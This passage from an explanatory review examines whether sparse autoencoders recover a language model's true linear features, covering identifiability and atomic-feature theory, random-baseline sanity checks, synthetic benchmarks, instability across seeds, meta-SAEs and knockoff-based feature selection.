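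(w_c − w_c′)·y = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the hidden factors, so if the classes point in enough different directions, y must be a linear function of z. The process that made the image and the network that takes it as input may both be highly nonlinear, but their nonlinearities cancel.

The theorem applies only if no two settings of the factors produce the same image and training reaches the global minimum. Klindt and colleagues point out that it also requires y to have as many dimensions as z, whereas in superposition y has fewer. They add that some factors, such as an object's orientation, don't fit a flat space.

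The proof also covers only the layer that feeds the final weighted sums. Lee and colleagues note that this limit is typical of theory in this field, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has explained the mismatch. The theorem gives a good reason to expect directions where a network has to read something out linearly, but less reason to expect them elsewhere.

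### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that linear features exist and work out what sparse autoencoders should then find. They assume that every activation is exactly Az, where the columns of A are the directions of M features, called atoms, and z is a non-negative code with at most K active entries. They also require different sparse codes to give clearly different activations, meaning that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

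From this they derive a rigidity theorem, with a computer-checked proof. A dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least K entries per input. A smaller one must use at least 2K for some input, and one of the same size that also uses K must contain the same entries, possibly in a different order.

To see why, imagine replacing the words "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single word for the two together. Scenes with both would take fewer words to describe, but describing a tree alone would take the combined word plus another that means "without the sidewalk".

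The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, at strengths varied enough to fill out the space they span. This is an idealization, since no finite collection of texts can meet the condition exactly. The condition fails more seriously when one feature implies another. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the theorem doesn't rule out the merged latent that causes absorption. Peng and colleagues have a separate result for such features, which assumes, among other things, that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one it implies.

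Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M. Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle for these smaller dictionaries: a dictionary of m latents with the right K and a nearly optimal error recovers the most common atoms. Specifically, it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms ranked below the m most common. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only like √m. For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms, before allowing for the unknown constant. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the proof guarantees.

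Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions with TopK autoencoders on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one | About 70% of directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents did |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share latents | 26% to 59% of directions matched |
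| Large dictionaries contain both general and specific latents | In three hierarchies, F1 at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This threshold is far above what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but it allows matching directions to be 45 degrees apart. For comparison, at most 15% of principal components matched across different texts.

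The results fit poorly with the view that latents simply split into narrower pieces as dictionaries grow. For words starting with "a", the general latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts. But k, the number of active latents, had also risen with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When the researchers gave the small dictionaries the larger k, the dip disappeared, so too few active latents may have caused the splitting, as *Sparse but Wrong* would suggest.

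The predictions are a weaker test of the strong hypothesis. If a model represented only its most common features as directions and the rest in some other way, dictionaries of different sizes would still share those common features. The evidence supports stable directions for many concepts, but it does not show that these directions account for everything in the activation. It also comes from finished embeddings, so Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside a language model next.

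Some researchers think curved shapes are compatible with atoms. Suppose latents for early, middle and late dates have perpendicular directions and overlapping ranges. As the date advances, one latent fades while the next grows, and the activation traces a curve. Small groups of latents have reproduced such curves for dates and colours. This shows atoms could produce the curve but doesn't settle whether the model computes with the atoms or with the curve.

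### Premises that the onion code breaks

The onion code can satisfy the formula Az. If the atoms are the tokens, the state 0.4·A + 1.16·B is a sparse, non-negative sum of directions. A dictionary that found those directions would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out the order of the tokens, which the network has to reproduce. The theory treats an entry of z as how strongly an atom is present, but in the onion code it encodes the token's positions. The entries also take only certain values, such as 0.16, 0.40 and 0.56, whereas the recovery principle assumes that they spread over a whole range.

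Making the atoms "B first", "B second" and so on would put the order into the code, but it would break the requirement that different sparse codes give different activations, because these atoms would all have the same direction. A state containing 0.4 of B could mean either that "B second" is fully present or that "B first" is present at 0.4. In the trained GRUs, unlike in the toy model, each number in the state can shrink at its own rate, so a token's direction may shift a little with its position. The linear probe's 1% suggests that this shift is too small to help.

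The identifiability theorem does not apply, for a different reason. It covers networks that predict one label from weighted sums of a representation. The GRU predicts up to nine tokens from its stored state and changes that state after each one, so only the first token has to be linearly readable at the start. The first token is linearly readable in the toy model because it always has the largest total.

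## Whether standard scores reveal a wrong assumption

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, how easily someone can describe its latents, and how well those latents work for detecting or changing something in the model. Wrong assumptions don't always lower the reconstruction score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that the correct dictionary can score worse than an incorrect one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines all three kinds of score by comparing ordinary autoencoders with ones whose parts stay random.

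### Autoencoders with random parts

The researchers built three baselines. In the main experiment, they gave each one 73,728 latents and trained it on 500 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

- *Frozen decoder.* The latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's rows are random and never change. Training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds for activating each latent.
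- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

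The table gives results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. The probing scores use only the best one or five latents for each concept, and guessing would score 0.5. In the causal editing test, researchers copy some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

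| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability was measured by having GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and a second copy use that description to predict which passages would activate the latent. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, and about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

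No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every score, and the paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each one. The researchers ran 30 comparisons across three layers of two models. The trained autoencoder was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30, on probing with one latent in 21, and on causal editing in 20. The editing test can also be uninformative. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, and even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma.

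The random baselines are also partly trained. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to detect real features, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active. A soft-frozen decoder can also move partway toward real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that start, and in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random direction.

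An autoencoder can score well on these tests with a dictionary that doesn't match the model's directions. A high probing score is especially easy to get because probing picks the best latent from tens of thousands, some of which will track a concept by chance. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary's assumptions fit the model. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

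### Synthetic features that most autoencoders missed

The same paper measured recovery directly, using synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The features had random directions and occurred independently, about 20 at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings were correct.

When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 in that case, but still explained about 67% of the variance.

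These activations satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, but they make it hard for a one-layer encoder to detect features, which sparse autoencoders assume it can do. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, features interfere severely with one another. A rough calculation for the equally common features suggests that even if the encoder's rows matched the true directions, more than 50 absent features would register above 1, the typical strength of a present one. TopK's success shows that training can still find the right directions, but optimisation alone doesn't explain the failures.

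TopK also recovered features best when the researchers used the synthetic model from *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated. Matryoshka did worst there, though it had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests on that model. Those tests measured how well latents detected features rather than how well their directions matched the features' directions, so the choice of score may explain part of the disagreement.

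### When the linear hypothesis is true by construction

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less crowded test, the Linear Representation Bench. It generates activations as sums of 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with roughly ten present at a time. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents. A feature counts as recovered if some encoder row has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its direction.

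| Method | Features recovered | With feature anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| ReLU, JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

Feature anchoring gives the autoencoder some of the true directions and penalises a few of its latents for departing from them. The scores exclude the anchored features, so the gains show that anchoring some latents helps the rest.

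The zeros for ReLU and JumpReLU reflect poor matches, not just a strict threshold. The average feature's best match had a similarity of 0.21 for ReLU and 0.24 for JumpReLU, while a rough calculation gives about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. Even in a good autoencoder, encoder rows can differ from the features' directions, so this score may understate what an autoencoder has learned. But curved or otherwise nonlinear concepts can't explain the low scores, because the data contain none. A poor dictionary for a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

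BatchTopK's 85% on the Bench is far above its results in *Sanity Checks*. The Bench has much less interference than *Sanity Checks* and has 16 latents per feature instead of one.

Tang and colleagues give two reasons why training can fail even when the hypothesis is true. One is that more than one dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each occurring alone, and three latents have directions and encoder rows at 45, −45 and 135 degrees. ReLU gives (1, 0) the code (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 1) the code (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both reconstructions are exact, although every latent points 45 degrees away from the nearest feature. This solution uses two latents for each input when one would be enough, so a strict enough limit on active latents would exclude it.

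The other reason is that training can get stuck. With the same two features and only two latents, one latent can have the encoder row (1, 1) and the direction (½, ½), so that it responds to both features, while the other never activates. The total squared error is then 1, although the correct dictionary has an error of 0. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error. Tang and colleagues prove that such points, called partial minima, exist for a wide range of feature groupings in shared latents.

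Changing the encoder and decoder together can sometimes lead away from a partial minimum, so the proof doesn't show how often training ends at one. The theory also assumes that features are so rare that they almost always occur alone. Features in the Bench are about ten times too common for this to hold, so the theory doesn't directly explain the Bench's results. There is better evidence that real training gets stuck from an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, where resetting inactive latents after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss.

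### Different seeds, different latents

If an autoencoder found the model's own features, it should find the same ones whatever its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set those weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other autoencoder.

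With 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared across seeds, compared with only 30% for about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these looked meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10.

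More latents or a larger k reduced the overlap. Longer training increased it, but may not make every latent reappear across runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

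Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. An autoencoder can therefore score well even if many of its latents would not reappear in another run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

Measuring whether latents are stable across seeds can reveal a problem that does not show up in interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

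Stable latents can still be wrong. ReLU autoencoders were the most stable in this study, with under 1% of latents unstable, but they recovered no features in the Linear Representation Bench. Correlated features can also bias every run towards the same mixtures of those features.

### Whether instability reflects geometry

Bhalla and colleagues argue that instability is to be expected if concepts lie on manifolds, because many sets of latents can tile the same curve equally well and different seeds may lead to different sets. They likewise explain that descriptions of single latents can be poor or misleading because only the whole group has a clear meaning. On this view, these negative results come from reading each latent as a separate concept.

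The argument can't explain the results in *Sanity Checks* and the Bench, because their synthetic features are ordinary directions, with no curves to tile. Simple curves also can't produce much instability under the usual test. If each of two dictionaries has at least four latents evenly spaced around the same circle, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.7, which counts as a match.

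Shapes that fill more dimensions could produce mismatches between dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary covers ten dimensions with 20 latents, one at each end of ten perpendicular axes. If a second dictionary uses a randomly rotated copy of this arrangement, a latent's best match will typically have a similarity of about 0.6.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested part of the argument by comparing dictionaries across seeds, which Bhalla and colleagues don't do in their main text. They found that the unstable latents from one run lay mostly in the same subspace as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked almost as well on a new run as on the original.

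However, this subspace is large. Its effective dimension was about 59% to 65% of that of the whole activation space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The result is consistent with different runs dividing a shared region differently, but it doesn't show that the region consists of low-dimensional manifolds.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The autoencoders nearly always recovered the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Latents spread evenly around the plane would have matched more often, so the autoencoders probably mixed in directions from outside it. The experiment shows that a shared subspace can make latents unstable, but not that it causes most of the instability in language models.

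A stronger test would use a quantity whose curve researchers already know, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could train dictionaries with several random seeds and find the group of latents that represents the count in each. If the geometric explanation is right, the groups should span the same subspace, and a mapping learned on some texts should convert one group's code into another's on new texts. Groups of unrelated latents would serve as a control. If the codes gave different positions on the curve for the same text, the dictionaries would differ in more than how they divide the curve.

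### Latents as basic units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's basic units. These units would form a unique and complete set, and none could be broken down further. The results across seeds count against uniqueness. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the other two properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

A method called stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If the error increases, the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, and adding the latent counts it twice.

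Larger dictionaries not only split the latents of smaller ones but also add latents for information the smaller ones miss. In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary of 768, and adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's average squared error was 3.29 where that latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere.

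Sparse autoencoders also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though "blue square" isn't a basic unit of the model's representation.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 latents. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

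The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent unexplained. Because it is itself a sparse autoencoder, it would return a sum of parts even for a direction that functions as a single unit in the model. However, the parts resemble latents from an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the meta-SAE.

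These results don't rule out the atomic features that Peng and colleagues assume, especially since most directions in the smallest dictionaries reappeared in every larger one. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether basic units exist, but their evidence suggests that making the dictionary larger isn't enough to find them.

### Controlling for lucky latents

Among thousands of latents checked against a concept, some will match it by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoff variables. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the answer. If a latent is no more useful than its knockoff, its apparent usefulness may be luck.

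Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents, out of 32,768, in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M. A classifier used the latents and their knockoffs together to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Each latent then received the score

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a useless latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method selects latents with W above a threshold t, which it sets as low as possible while keeping

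(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This selected 129 latents, of which at most about 13 should be false discoveries on average.

That guarantee depends on the knockoffs accurately imitating the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but a sparse latent is zero at most tokens, so the true error rate may differ. Enkhbayar also goes too far in treating the 383 rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations, because a latent for legal language could describe the model well and still be useless for judging film reviews.

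The knockoff test can't detect a wrong assumption about how the model stores concepts. A latent from one of the frozen baselines would also pass if it helped predict sentiment. The test accounts for latents being selected by chance, but it doesn't check whether their directions match the model's.

### Use without a correct dictionary

Sparse autoencoders can still be useful when their latents are not the model's own units. Bhalla and colleagues note that researchers have used these autoencoders to debug deployed neural networks and to find candidate biomarkers that an epigenetics model had learned. However, *Sanity Checks* cites studies in which simpler methods did better on practical tasks.

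Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes for each task. Gerasimov and colleagues selected for stability by pooling latents from many runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but building it required training several autoencoders first.

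Latents are most reliable as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test without them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used latents to find the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then confirmed its role by changing the model's activations directly. That result would hold even if training with another seed had produced different latents.
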